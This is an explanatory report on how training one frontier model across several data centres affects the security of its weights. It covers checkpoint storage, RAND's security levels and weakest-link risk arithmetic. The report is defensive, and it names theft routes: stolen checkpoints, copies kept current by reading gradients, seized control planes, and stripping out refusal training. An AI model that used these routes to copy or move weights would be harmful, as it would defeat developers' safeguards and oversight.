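# Multi-Site Training and the Security of Frontier Model Weights

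## What is multi-site training, and what would a thief want from it?

Multi-site training means training a single AI model in two or more data centres at once. One developer controls all the sites, private fibre-optic lines connect them, and the machines at every site work on the same model for the whole run. Developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their day, have adopted this method because one training run can now need more electricity than a single location can easily supply. Multi-site training matters for security because a finished model is a set of files, and anyone who copies the files has the model.

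### What the files contain

A large language model is a long chain of multiplications and additions. Training gradually adjusts most of the numbers in that chain until the model predicts text well. These learned numbers are the model's weights, and a frontier model has hundreds of billions or trillions of them. At two bytes per weight, a common format, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

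RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) explains why a thief would want a model's weights above all. The weights contain the results of everything expensive about the model, including the computing, the data and the engineers' accumulated techniques. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A rival rebuilding such weights from scratch would have to pay for all of that again. A thief who has them needs only the model's architecture, which is the layout of the network, and enough computing to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Many employees know the architecture, it takes up little space, and a thief might be able to work it out from the structure of the weights.

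A thief who copies a model's weights escapes most of the developer's safeguards. When a customer uses a model over the internet, each request passes through the developer's servers, where the developer can screen questions, block answers, keep logs and close accounts. None of these controls apply when a thief runs the copy on other machines, which is why RAND thought misuse "without restrictions or monitoring" entirely feasible. The copy does keep the model's trained tendency to refuse some requests, but whoever holds the weights can remove it with further training. The developer also cannot recall a stolen copy. By early 2024, RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that ranked among the best of their time.

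The techniques and know-how behind the models are also worth stealing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, deals with these, some of which can escape through a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Weights, by contrast, are too large for anyone to memorize. RAND counted their size as an advantage for the defender, since large files are easier to watch and harder to move unnoticed. The worry is that multi-site training erodes this advantage.

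### How several sites train one model

At each training step, the machines process a batch of text and calculate how much to raise or lower each weight to reduce the model's errors. This list of adjustments is called the gradient. It has one entry for each weight, so it is about as large as the model itself.

The simplest way to share the work among sites is to share out the batch. Engineers call this data parallelism. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, a 2025 analysis from a research institute that tracks trends in computing, and Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024), in *Multi-Datacenter Training*, a study from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, describe essentially the same cycle:

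1. Every site begins the step with an identical copy of the weights.
2. Each site takes a share of the batch in proportion to its computing power. If one campus has 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) and another has 75,000, they take four sevenths and three sevenths.
3. Each site computes a gradient from its own share.
4. The sites exchange gradients and average them, giving more influence to the sites that processed more text.
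5. Every site applies the same averaged gradient to its own copy, so that all the copies match again.

Suppose site *k* processes *n*ₖ of the *N* tokens in the batch and computes an average gradient *g*ₖ. The sites together compute *g* = (*n*₁*g*₁ + *n*₂*g*₂ + …) / *N*, and each then sets its weights to *w* − *ηg*, where *w* is the old weights and *η* is the step size. Apart from rounding, *g* is exactly the gradient that a single site would have computed from the whole batch. Real runs use a more complicated update rule, but every site applies the same rule to the same inputs and gets the same result. Exchanging and averaging the gradients is called the synchronization step.

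Inside a data centre, engineers usually split the model itself among many chips, either by layers (pipeline parallelism) or by breaking up individual matrix multiplications (tensor parallelism). In a post on its NeMo training software, the chipmaker NVIDIA advises against tensor parallelism between distant sites because the chips would have to exchange too much data too often. Data parallelism and pipeline parallelism are less affected by delay. The choice affects security because data parallelism puts the whole model at every site, while splitting the layers between sites need not.

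Distance slows the exchange of gradients between sites. Patel and colleagues estimate that light in fibre takes about 43 milliseconds to make the round trip between the American coasts, and telecom equipment adds to that. In *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Microsoft's announcement of its linked sites, Azure's chief technology officer, Mark Russinovich, explains that if any part of the process is slow, the rest of the GPUs sit idle until it finishes. Engineers have two main remedies. The first is to reduce long-distance traffic by combining gradients within each site, sending only the combined result over the inter-site link, and then distributing the answer to the local chips. NVIDIA's software does this, and it also hides part of the delay by sending data in chunks while computation continues. The second is to synchronize less often, letting the sites' copies of the model diverge in between.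 This greatly reduces traffic but may lower the model's quality. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that every current frontier model had been trained by synchronizing at every step, though they expected developers to synchronize less strictly in future.

### Why developers spread out, and why many would rather not

Developers train across multiple sites mainly because of electricity. Epoch AI compared the planned size of the largest campuses, 1.2 to 1.5 gigawatts, with the world's biggest aluminium smelters, and projected training clusters of 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade. Almost no single location on the grid has that much spare power. Among American gas plants that stand idle for much of the year, the best candidate Epoch AI found had roughly 800 megawatts of unused capacity. Spare power is plentiful in total but scattered, and a developer can use it by linking sites. Epoch AI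 analysed a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run across 23 such sites and judged it technically feasible.

Grid connections are also slow to get. The property firm JLL puts the average wait in the main data-centre markets at more than four years, a figure that appears in Help Net Security's *Traefik Labs adds policy-aware failover and audit trails to AI inference grids* (2026). Epoch AI put the wait at more than 55 months for requests of 200 megawatts or more. Utilities are cautious because they must build expensive lines for a customer that may go bankrupt or lose interest. Several medium-sized contracts in different regions look safer to them than one giant contract, since another buyer could more easily take over a medium-sized load. Microsoft says it built its second site so far from the first because of land and power.

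Local politics now pushes in the same direction, though less clearly. In *There's a catch with smaller AI data centers*, Lorica (2026) notes that the incoming governor of Texas has pledged to pause approvals of new data centres, but he doubts that smaller sites would escape such opposition. Regulators in parts of the eastern United States have approved a rule that counts together related facilities within a mile of each other once their combined demand reaches 50 megawatts, and splitting a project may only spread the noise and pollution over more neighbourhoods.

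A single campus is more convenient, however. Every link between sites can break, and the software for scheduling, saving and synchronizing the run becomes more complicated with multiple sites. Fibre routes across state lines need permits from many authorities. The most important consideration seems to me to be Epoch AI's point about the future, that a campus can run any training method that works between distant sites, while methods that need very heavy communication may work only on a campus.

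A developer who builds one campus keeps both options. The energy and computing company Crusoe, for example, says it designed its 1.8-gigawatt Wyoming campus to grow to 10 gigawatts. Researchers from Ohio State University said at the Supercomputing 2026 conference that fast links between two large clusters do not make them behave like one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*. Epoch AI expected developers to seek the biggest single sites they could get and to spread out only when they had to.

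### What is running, and what companies have only announced

The public evidence is good for short distances and thin for long ones.

Google has a long record of multi-site training. According to Patel and colleagues, it trained Gemini 1 Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models, across several data centres. They also mapped the campuses that Google could join together: three around Council Bluffs, Iowa, and Omaha, Nebraska, about 15 miles (24 km) from one another, and a fourth about 50 miles (80 km) away in Lincoln. Epoch AI reports that Google trained Gemini 2.5 using data parallelism across several nearby buildings. It suspects there were two to four, perhaps all on the New Albany campus in Ohio, but this is an educated guess based on how much computing the run probably needed.

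New Albany is also the home of Prometheus, the cluster behind Meta's recent models. In February 2026, when the cluster was still partly a plan, Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) described one gigawatt of capacity that would span several buildings in one region, joined by a special network layer. By 19 October, Lee, Bayani and colleagues (2026), in *Inside Prometheus*, credited this infrastructure with the company's Muse family of models. A day later, Exame's *Com nome de titã grego, supercomputador da Meta* (2026) reported, from Meta's account, that the first phase was complete and held hundreds of thousands of GPUs, and that Meta had trained Muse Wonder there. According to Lorica, the network reaches more than 100 km. So at least one developer has spread out at about a gigawatt, well below the scale at which Epoch AI thought this would become the preferred choice. Still, training Muse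 Wonder at Prometheus does not by itself establish that a single run used buildings at opposite ends of the network.

The clearest result at around 1,000 km is NVIDIA's own test, which Epoch AI dates to May 2025. NVIDIA's engineers trained Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion weights, on 3,072 GPUs in a Chicago data centre, then again with half of the GPUs in Chicago and half in Ashburn, Virginia, using Oracle's cloud at both ends. A signal took 21 milliseconds to travel from one site to the other and back. The two-site run kept over 96% of the single-site speed. The test was a vendor's demonstration of its own software, used about a hundredth of the GPUs that a frontier cluster now holds, and measured speed without comparing the quality of the two models. Still, it shows that 1,000 km of fibre need not slow training much.

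Microsoft has made the most ambitious promises. Its Atlanta data centre, part of a family called Fairwater, began operating in October 2025. Dedicated fibre links it to a sister site in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, a little over 1,000 km away in a straight line. The company says it has laid or repurposed 120,000 miles of fibre for this network, and it describes the linked sites as one "superfactory" that can work on a single job. But the Wisconsin site officially opened only in June 2026, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft запустила свой самый мощный ИИ ЦОД Fairwater в Висконсине* (2026), a Russian trade report that relays Datacenter Dynamics. Microsoft's announcement named no model that had trained across both sites. It is evidence that the link exists and that Microsoft intends to use it, but not that a frontier training run has been completed across the two sites.

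Beyond that, the examples are small. Lorica describes how the company Core Automation trained a model of roughly 32 billion weights on clusters 9,000 miles apart, in the United States and Asia, over a link of 25 gigabits per second. At two bytes per weight, sending one full gradient over this link takes about twenty seconds, which explains why the sites exchanged updates less frequently. Core Automation reported slightly better results than its baseline. A separate experiment across three supercomputers produced a worse model than centralized training, but Lorica warns against comparing the two experiments because they used different models and methods. Google introduced a network design called Virgo in 2026 for workloads that outgrow one data centre, and Cisco and Marvell are developing hardware for links between regions. Tom's Hardware calls the technology "(almost) here", which seems fair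 for distances beyond a metropolitan area.

### RAND's five Security Levels

Whether a site is secure depends on who is trying to get in. RAND's 2024 report sorts attackers into five groups by resources and skill, and defines a Security Level (SL) for each.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers who attack at random |
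| SL2 | Professionals who take easy opportunities | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority or untargeted attacks |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, well-funded terrorist organizations, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state-level institutions on standard operations | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies that can mount more than 100 such operations a year |
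| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | The handful of operations to which such a state gives its best people and tools |

A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart the attacker its level is meant to stop, but at SL5 one could only "plausibly" claim this, and only for most operations. RAND gives each level a benchmark, a list of security measures that includes everything from the levels below. It offers these lists as a starting point for security teams and says it does not intend them as a compliance standard. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet attainable.

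RAND built the benchmarks from interviews with about thirty experts, who largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. The upper levels are therefore better defined by the attacker they name than by the measures they list.

The framework remains in use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied its five-level structure to algorithmic secrets in July 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for AI data centres, takes its name from RAND's top level and aims to defend against the same kind of attacker.

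### The claim

This report examines the claim that training a model across several sites makes its weights easier to steal than training it at one. The claim has three parts, and each conflicts with something in RAND's benchmarks.

The argument about copies assumes data parallelism, in which every site needs the full, current weights to compute its share of the batch. Sites may also store checkpoints, the saved states from which a run can restart. RAND's SL2 benchmark calls for the developer to keep all copies on a limited number of monitored systems. By this argument, each new site adds another location with a complete copy, and a thief can target the least protected one.

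Each new site adds guards, technicians, network engineers and often the staff of a landlord or cloud provider. Administrators who run several sites from one set of tools may be able to reach all of them. From SL3 upwards, RAND considers it critical to reduce the number of people with authorized access, because it counts insiders among the attackers from that level on.

The part about links concerns the size of the weights. RAND's SL4 benchmark includes hardware that limits how fast data can leave the systems that store them. Because the weights are large, a thief would need a long time to get them out under such an egress cap. But sites that train together must send each other gradients about as large as the model for weeks or months, and in the strict version of the method they do so at every step. According to the claim, any cap that allowed this traffic would be too loose to stop a thief.

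## Where do copies of the weights sit during a multi-site run?

A large training run at a single site can hold more than a hundred complete copies of the weights, most of them in the memory of working machines, so the number of copies does not match the number of sites. To see what extra sites change, we have to follow the model's state, meaning everything the run needs in order to continue, from the chips where it changes every few seconds to the archive where a saved version may stay for years.

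### From the chips to the archive

The current weights sit in the memory of the accelerators, the GPUs and similar chips that do the training. A frontier model does not fit on one accelerator, so engineers spread each copy over a group of them and run many such groups side by side on different text. A guide to checkpoint storage from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a model with 100 billion weights that trains on 4,000 accelerators, eight to a machine. Each copy takes 32 accelerators, so the cluster holds 4,000 / 32 = 125 complete copies, or replicas. This is data parallelism inside one building, and it makes all 125 replicas identical again after every training step.

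A training run needs checkpoints because a machine failure erases the memory of that machine's accelerators and usually stops the whole job. AWS calculates that if each machine has a 0.1 percent chance of failing on a given day, a cluster of 500 machines suffers a failure about every two days. *Save early and often with multi-tier checkpointing* (Messer and Kakurin, Google, 2025) puts the interval at a few hours for clusters with tens of thousands of accelerators.

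Google's system saves each checkpoint in several places. Each machine first writes its share to its own main memory, which is fast, but that copy is lost if the machine fails. The software then makes sure that a "near" machine with a quick connection and a "far" machine less likely to suffer the same fault also hold the data. In a data-parallel run, other machines already have identical data, so the software pairs them up and each checks the other's copy instead of sending a new one. Finally, the system backs the checkpoint up to Google's Cloud Storage, an object store that keeps files apart from the training machines and can remain available if those machines fail. After a failure, a replacement machine fetches its share from a neighbour if it can and from the object store if it can't.

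Some developers add a shared file system, which works like one very large disk that the whole cluster can read and write, between the machines' memory and the object store. AWS describes customers who use both a shared file system and an object store. The object store can also serve as the archive. Google's software deletes old checkpoints automatically, but engineers may want to keep some so they can return to an earlier point if training goes wrong, compare the model at different stages, or start a specialized version from a saved state. Developers rarely publish how many checkpoints they keep.

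Researchers may also have copied weights to other servers without anyone tracking it. RAND's SL2 benchmark allows for this possibility and requires developers to prevent such copies or search for them regularly. It also rules out keeping weights on laptops. But in the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of a cross-industry group working towards SL5, mentioned that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, though she expected developers to scale this back.

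### What a checkpoint contains, and what a thief would take

A checkpoint includes more than the weights. *FailBench* (2026), which compares eight ways for a training run to survive crashes, lists the optimizer state and the random-number generator state alongside the model. AWS also lists the learning-rate schedule and various measurements of progress.

The optimizer state is the only one of these extras that takes up much space. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Common optimizers store two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares, and use them to choose how far to move that weight. Each average is four bytes and the weight itself is two, so a complete checkpoint of a model with *P* weights takes up about 10*P* bytes, 80 percent of which is optimizer state.

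| What someone would copy | 100 billion weights | 1 trillion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Complete checkpoint, 10 bytes per weight | 1 TB | 10 TB |
| Weights alone, 2 bytes each | 200 GB | 2 TB |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits each | 50 GB | 500 GB |
| RAND's planning assumption, at most a tenth of the weights' size | 20 GB | 200 GB |

A thief does not need the optimizer state to run the model, only to continue the training run exactly where it stopped. A thief who wanted to train the model further could start with a fresh optimizer state, as engineers routinely do when they adapt a finished model.

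The lower rows of the table show why RAND urged caution. Models often still work well when each weight is rounded to four bits. Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some parts of the network process each token, and RAND thought that even a quarter of such a model's weights might provide dangerous capabilities. It therefore advised developers to assume an effective size at least ten times smaller than the real one. That is a safety margin, so the last row does not give the measured size of a working model. Still, a defender who plans around the 10-terabyte checkpoint of a trillion-weight model could overestimate the effective size by a factor of 50.

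The value of a checkpoint also depends on how late in the run it was saved. A checkpoint from the first week is a poor model, but one from the last week is close to the finished product of pretraining, the long first phase in which the model learns from text. A late checkpoint also usually predates the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so a thief would have no refusals to remove.

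### How often the run saves itself

Developers choose the interval between checkpoints by balancing the training time lost to saving against the work they would have to repeat after a failure. If each save delays training by *C* minutes and failures come every *M* minutes on average, the best interval under the Young–Daly rule is about √(2*CM*) minutes.

According to *Checkmate* (Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Meta reported 419 failures over a 54-day Llama 3 run, or roughly one every three hours, which is a realistic value for *M*. The rule then gives an interval of about 19 minutes if each save takes a minute, and under six minutes if it takes five seconds. With a 30-minute interval, a failure loses 15 minutes of work on average, or 4,096 GPU-hours on 16,384 GPUs.

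Saving a checkpoint now takes fewer resources, and the intervals between saves have shrunk. Messer and Kakurin report that customers of one Google service could once save only every 30 minutes and can now save at intervals of less than five. *TierCheck* (2026), a research system, saved models of 20 billion weights every five training steps while slowing training by no more than 3.5 percent. A 54-day run that saved every five minutes would write more than 15,000 checkpoints, so old ones must be deleted automatically. Any checkpoint left undeleted is a complete copy of the model at the moment it was saved.

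Some techniques for surviving failures add copies of the weights, while others reduce them. *FailBench* tested one method that copies the full model and optimizer state to another machine at every step, and another that keeps two such copies per save. *FFTrainer* (2025) identifies which parts of the state many machines share and routinely saves only the parts that a single machine holds. As a fallback, it also writes a complete checkpoint at long intervals, such as every 500 steps. The *FFTrainer* method was designed for speed, but a security team would prefer it because it stores fewer copies.

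*Checkmate* is the most interesting case for security. Applying the same update to identical copies of a model gives identical results, so Bhardwaj and colleagues could keep a backup without interrupting the accelerators. Network switches send duplicates of the final, averaged gradients to a "shadow cluster" of ordinary servers, which applies each update to its own copy of the model. A prototype with 12 training machines and four shadow machines produced a new checkpoint at every step with almost no loss of speed.

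The shadow cluster holds another complete, up-to-date copy of the weights on machines that do no training. A thief who stole one complete checkpoint, including the optimizer state, and could then read every gradient would be able to keep their own copy up to date in the same way until the run ended, without accessing the weights again. The optimizer state is worth stealing for this purpose, and the traffic between sites needs encryption as much as the files do.

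### Counting copies at one site and at four

To count the copies, suppose the developer in the AWS example spreads the same 4,000 accelerators over four sites, with 32 replicas at one site and 31 at each of the other three. Each machine keeps its share of the latest checkpoint in main memory. Each site has a shared file system with the two most recent checkpoints, and a single object store at a separate location holds ten more, including the archive. The numbers of stored checkpoints are assumptions, but reasonable alternatives do not change the pattern.

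| Where complete copies sit | One site | Four sites |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory | 125 | 125 |
| Main memory of the machines | 125 | 125 |
| Shared file systems | 2 | 8 |
| Object store and archive | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | **262** | **268** |
| Locations with at least one complete copy | 2 | 5 |

Splitting a run among four sites barely changes the total number of copies. The number of replicas depends on how many accelerators the run uses, not where they are. The six extra copies all come from the additional file systems, and a developer could avoid them by saving everything to one store. But the number of locations rises from two to five. Each added location has its own doors, staff and network equipment, and each contains everything a thief needs. The number of locations is therefore a better measure of the added danger than the number of copies.

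The copies also differ in how easy they are to steal. A checkpoint in a file system is a set of files, and one stolen credential may be enough to read it. The weights in accelerator memory are split into 32 pieces across four machines and change at every step, so a thief would need control of those machines or of the software that runs them. But the training software already contains a function that collects the pieces and writes them out as files, so an attacker who can change where that function saves does not have to assemble them. A site without checkpoint storage is therefore only somewhat safer than one with it.

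The additional sites hold identical states, so each can serve as a distant backup for the others, just as neighbouring machines do in Google's system. A developer might then need fewer stored checkpoints, but data parallelism would still require at least one complete set of live weights at every site.

### Splitting the layers between sites

That minimum follows from how a site computes a gradient. The site passes its text forward through every layer of the model, compares the prediction with the real text, and then works backward through every layer to find how each weight contributed to the error. A site that lacks some of the layers cannot do this alone.

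Pipeline parallelism instead splits the model's layers among the sites. With four sites, each might hold a quarter of the layers. The first site runs the text through its layers and sends the intermediate results to the second, and so on until the last site computes the error. The gradients then travel back along the chain, and each site updates its own layers without ever receiving the weights of the others. A thief who broke into one site would get a quarter of the network, which cannot produce text by itself.

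In exchange, some sites sit idle part of the time. Engineers divide each batch into *m* pieces so that all the sites can work at once, but the last site must wait for the first piece to arrive, and the first site runs out of work before the last piece returns. If each of the *S* sites spends time *t* on each piece, and a signal takes *R* to reach the next site and come back, then a step takes roughly (*m* + *S* − 1)*t* + (*S* − 1)*R*, compared with *mt* if no site had to wait.

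With four sites, 32 pieces of 0.2 seconds each, and a 21-millisecond round trip (the delay between Chicago and northern Virginia in NVIDIA's test), a step takes about 7.1 seconds instead of 6.4, so the run keeps 91 percent of its speed. With 128 pieces a quarter of the size, it keeps 97 percent, similar to what NVIDIA measured for data parallelism. Almost all the loss comes from sites sitting idle rather than from distance.

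This estimate assumes a link with enough capacity. For every token, a list of numbers crosses each boundary going forward and an equally long list comes back. With 10 million tokens per step and 16,000 two-byte numbers per token, that is 320 gigabytes each way. The gradient is 200 gigabytes for a 100-billion-weight model but 2 terabytes for a trillion-weight model, so splitting the layers could reduce the traffic for the largest models.

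Speed is therefore a weaker objection to splitting the layers across sites than it first appears, and the loss of flexibility matters more. If a site goes down, a data-parallel run can restart at the remaining sites with a smaller batch, but a run with split layers has to stop because the model is incomplete. Engineers also have to match each site's share of the layers to its computing power, and divide the layers again whenever a site grows.

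Splitting the layers could reduce the number of locations with complete weights from five to one, but not to zero, because the developer must eventually assemble the whole model somewhere, to test it during the run or to release it afterwards. If all four sites save their parts to the same object store, that store holds the full model from the first checkpoint onwards. A thief with most of the layers might also be able to retrain the missing ones for far less than the cost of the original run, though how much less is uncertain.

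### RAND's advice to centralize

RAND recommends keeping the weights in few locations because a developer can log, encrypt and restrict access only to copies it knows about. Many other protections therefore depend on centralizing the copies. RAND also warned that a thief could take the weights from a less secure copy, however well the developer guards the main ones. When it announced the report, RAND (2024) listed centralization first among its urgent measures and said that developers had not widely adopted any of them, although all were feasible within a year.

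The SL3 benchmark does not ban multi-site training. It calls for "a small number of centrally managed locations" and expressly allows separate copies for training, research and production. It also lists setting up a new data centre as a legitimate reason to copy the full weights. RAND gives no maximum number of locations. Four training sites under one set of controls could count as a small number, but forty probably could not.

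The rules on making new copies are harder to reconcile with a multi-site run. At SL3, several people, including a senior executive, must approve each authorized copy of the full weights, and no more than 20 people may be able to make one. A run that saves a checkpoint every five minutes at four sites cannot get separate approval for each one. However, RAND's text says the approval can cover a number of copies fixed in advance. A developer could therefore approve a layout at the start, specifying the sites, the stores and how many checkpoints each may keep, and let the software replace old checkpoints within those limits. Letting software pick backup machines on its own, or adding a fifth site halfway through the run, would violate the approved layout.

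SL3 also forbids third-party services from accessing the weights, which may be hard to ensure at a site in a rented building or a commercial cloud. SL5 clearly conflicts with multi-site training, because RAND wants weights kept in a completely isolated network except when they are in production use, and a training run that spans several sites needs a permanent connection between them.

It is hard to tell from outside how closely developers follow this advice. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with some still well below, but she stressed that none of this is public. *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) makes RAND's benchmark more concrete by proposing 262 controls, adapted from a catalogue by the US standards agency NIST, that a developer could put in place within six to 12 months. A central register of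 models, which RAND includes in another list of controls, would be the natural place to record the copies at each site.

### But don't released models go everywhere anyway?

A sceptic can reply that protecting the weights at four training sites is wasted effort if twenty sites will soon hold them. Once a developer releases a model, it copies the weights to data centres around the world so that customers get quick answers, and each of those sites needs the complete model.

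For models already in use, the objection is largely right, and is becoming more so. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026), customers are asking developers to run valuable frontier models on infrastructure that the customers control, including "sovereign clouds" that keep data within a country's borders. The developer then loses physical control of the machines as well. RAND points out that when a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, there is nothing left to protect.

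Before a model is released, serving sites hold no copies of its weights, so the training sites and their storage account for nearly all the exposure. Theft would also do the most damage during this period, because a rival would get the model before its developer had earned anything from it or finished checking what it can do. Some models never reach customers. A developer may keep one for internal research, use it to produce training data for cheaper models, or hold it back because it judges the model too dangerous.

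By a rough count, using more training sites increases the weights' exposure by a much smaller proportion if the model is later released. Suppose training takes three months and twenty sites then serve the model for a year, with a complete copy of the weights at each site. With one training site, the copies spend 3 site-months in training and 240 in serving, or 243 in all. With four training sites, the total is 252, about 4 percent more. If the developer never releases the model, the total rises from 3 to 12. This crudely treats a month at any site as equally risky, but better weighting would be unlikely to make the two cases similar. A frontier developer also usually trains its next model while serving the current one, so the copies at the training sites are of the newer model.

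Serving and training sites should also be treated differently because serving is a narrower task. A serving site takes in text and returns tokens, and its software need not change much from day to day. RAND suggested this kind of interface for production, one that gives users no direct way to read the weights. Training requires code that researchers keep changing, machines that write huge files, and heavy traffic in several directions. A serving site is more exposed in one respect, since it accepts requests from strangers all day and a training cluster should accept none. Still, its narrow task makes it easier for engineers to restrict the software and traffic it allows.

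One approach is confidential computing, in which the processor keeps a program and its data in a protected area of memory that even the machine's operator cannot read. The processor also produces a cryptographic proof, called an attestation, of what software is running. A joint paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic describes how these tools could protect the customer's data and the model's weights while the model answers requests.

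A standard from the company OPAQUE, reported by Help Net Security, covers copies of the weights outside the developer's control. The weights arrive encrypted. The machine sends proof of its hardware and software to a key broker, which releases the decryption key only if the proof meets the developer's conditions. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip, and on AMD and Intel servers. But the public test suite uses synthetic evidence and checks only the logic of the protocol. Also, if an attacker has physically extracted a signing key from a chip, the signatures still look valid. This is a serious gap against a state that can get physical access to the machines.

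### RAND's design for highly secure serving sites

The most ambitious proposal for serving copies is RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), which sets out a design for SL5 facilities that hold trained models and only run them (a process called inference). In 2024, RAND identified models in production as an obstacle to SL5 that needed more research. In the 2026 report, it says that developers can build such sites with proven technology.

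RAND's design divides the facility into strictly separate parts and controls how data moves between them. Some connections use data diodes, hardware that physically allows data to pass in only one direction. A diode on the route where weights enter, for example, prevents them from leaving by that route. Answers to users still have to get out, so the protocols connecting the parts are especially important. The design calls for formal verification of these protocols, meaning a mathematical proof that they behave as specified. It also calls for equipment with as few features as possible, to give attackers fewer functions to exploit.

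The slides *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) show how engineers arrive at choices like these, using a safety-engineering method that starts with the losses to prevent and works back to the design. For an AI data centre facing a hostile state, Comer and Young chose fixed software, no networking, custom equipment, tight limits on what may physically enter, and as few people on site as possible, and they accepted intermittent service and delays. They saw little promise in adding controls to a general-purpose data centre, and preferred to think of the site as a "factory" with one product.

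RAND recommends such a factory for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because its limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted access rule out most other uses, including ordinary chatbots. The factory is still a plan, and RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step. The year before, Thiergart had left open whether developers could keep serving models at all under SL5. RAND gives a partial answer, which is that they could do so for a small set of customers who can accept the restrictions.

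Little of this applies to the training sites. The weights in a serving facility stay the same until the next version arrives, so each version can enter once through a one-way connection. In a data-parallel run, every site must send its gradient and receive the others' at each synchronization, which a one-way connection does not allow.

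## Is a run only as secure as its weakest site?

A run is usually less secure than its weakest site, because every other site adds some risk. The added risk depends on how many attackers there are, which systems the sites share, and whether an intruder can move between them. In the four-site example in the previous section, five locations held complete copies of the weights, and a thief would need to steal only one copy.

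### One copy is enough

A thief needs to steal the weights from only one site, and strong security at one site does not protect the copy at another. The thief can also look for the site with the oldest software or the most careless contractor, while the developer has to protect them all.

RAND warns about less secure copies for the same reason. One of its examples is Uber, which kept backups of its user databases in a test environment with weaker protection than the main system, where attackers found them. RAND also says that money spent on blocking malicious code does not make up for an unguarded door or an employee who takes bribes.

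Economists call this a weakest-link problem. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) compared rules for combining individual contributions to a common good. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contribution provides, and under the best-shot rule, as much as the largest provides. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applied these rules to computer systems and illustrated them with a city's defences. A single wall protects the city only as well as its lowest point, but if there are several walls, one behind another, only the highest matters. Copies of the weights at several sites are like stretches of a single wall. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a study of contests between attackers and defenders, describes the same imbalance, in which the defender must secure every vulnerable point while the attacker needs only one.

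According to Sandia Lab News (2025), three American national laboratories used a small version of this arrangement to train a prototype language model together without pooling their data. After each phase of training, software averages the three laboratories' weights and sends the result back to all of them. This protects each laboratory's data but puts the shared model at all three, so the model's secrecy depends on the least secure laboratory.

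### Putting numbers on the argument

Let *p*ᵢ be the chance that someone steals the weights from site *i* within a year. If thefts at different sites are independent, meaning that a theft at one site does not make a theft at another more or less likely, the weights stay safe only if every site holds out. The chance of at least one theft from *n* sites is therefore

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

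Nobody knows the values of *p*ᵢ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, so there is no record of past cases from which to estimate a rate. (The leaks that RAND counted evidently do not qualify as thefts.) The probabilities in this section are invented to show how the parts of the argument fit together, and are not estimates of how likely a theft is.

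Suppose three sites each have a 2 percent chance of theft per year and a fourth has a 10 percent chance, all independent. The chance of theft from at least one site is 1 − 0.98³ × 0.90, or about 15 percent, which is higher than the risk at the weakest site alone. Bringing the weak site down to 2 percent would lower the total to about 8 percent, while eliminating the risk at the other three sites instead would lower it only to 10 percent.

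This result best fits a situation where many groups try many sites. RAND's feasibility scores are for a single operation, and RAND warns that the chance of at least one success is higher if many operations are likely. A single attacker with one try would pick the weak site and have a 10 percent chance of success. In that case the run is exactly as secure as its weakest site, and lowering the chance of a successful attack there from 10 to 2 percent cuts the run's risk by a factor of five instead of two.

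The distinction matters for budgets. With many independent attackers, cutting the risk at a strong site by one percentage point lowers the total nearly as much as the same cut at the weak site, from 15.3 to 14.4 percent in either case. The weak site is the better place to spend mainly because its risk can fall further, and the first improvements there are probably the cheapest. With a single attacker who knows all the sites, spending on the strong ones doesn't reduce the risk until the weak one is as secure as they are. Real attackers lie somewhere between these cases, and they also adapt. If they find that the weak site has been strengthened, they may turn to the others, which would raise the 2 percent figures, so the total of 8 percent is probably too optimistic.

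### When one failure opens every site

Independence is the most doubtful assumption in the formula. *Computing Optimal Security Strategies for Interdependent Assets* (2012), which studies how to divide limited defences among targets, calls this assumption an important restriction. Without it, though, a planner must in principle consider every combination of defences. Sites that train together depend on one another more than most targets do, because one developer usually runs them all with the same tools.

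The control plane consists of the systems that administer machines, identities, firmware and jobs. Many servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart the machine or replace its firmware remotely. Other parts of the control plane decide which programs run where and who may log in. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a think tank's review of existing standards, calls this layer a "blast radius multiplier" because an attacker who takes it over can spread across a whole cluster. It recommends treating the management network as "Tier-0", security teams' label for systems that control all the others. If the same control plane runs four sites, an attacker who takes it over could spread beyond one site.

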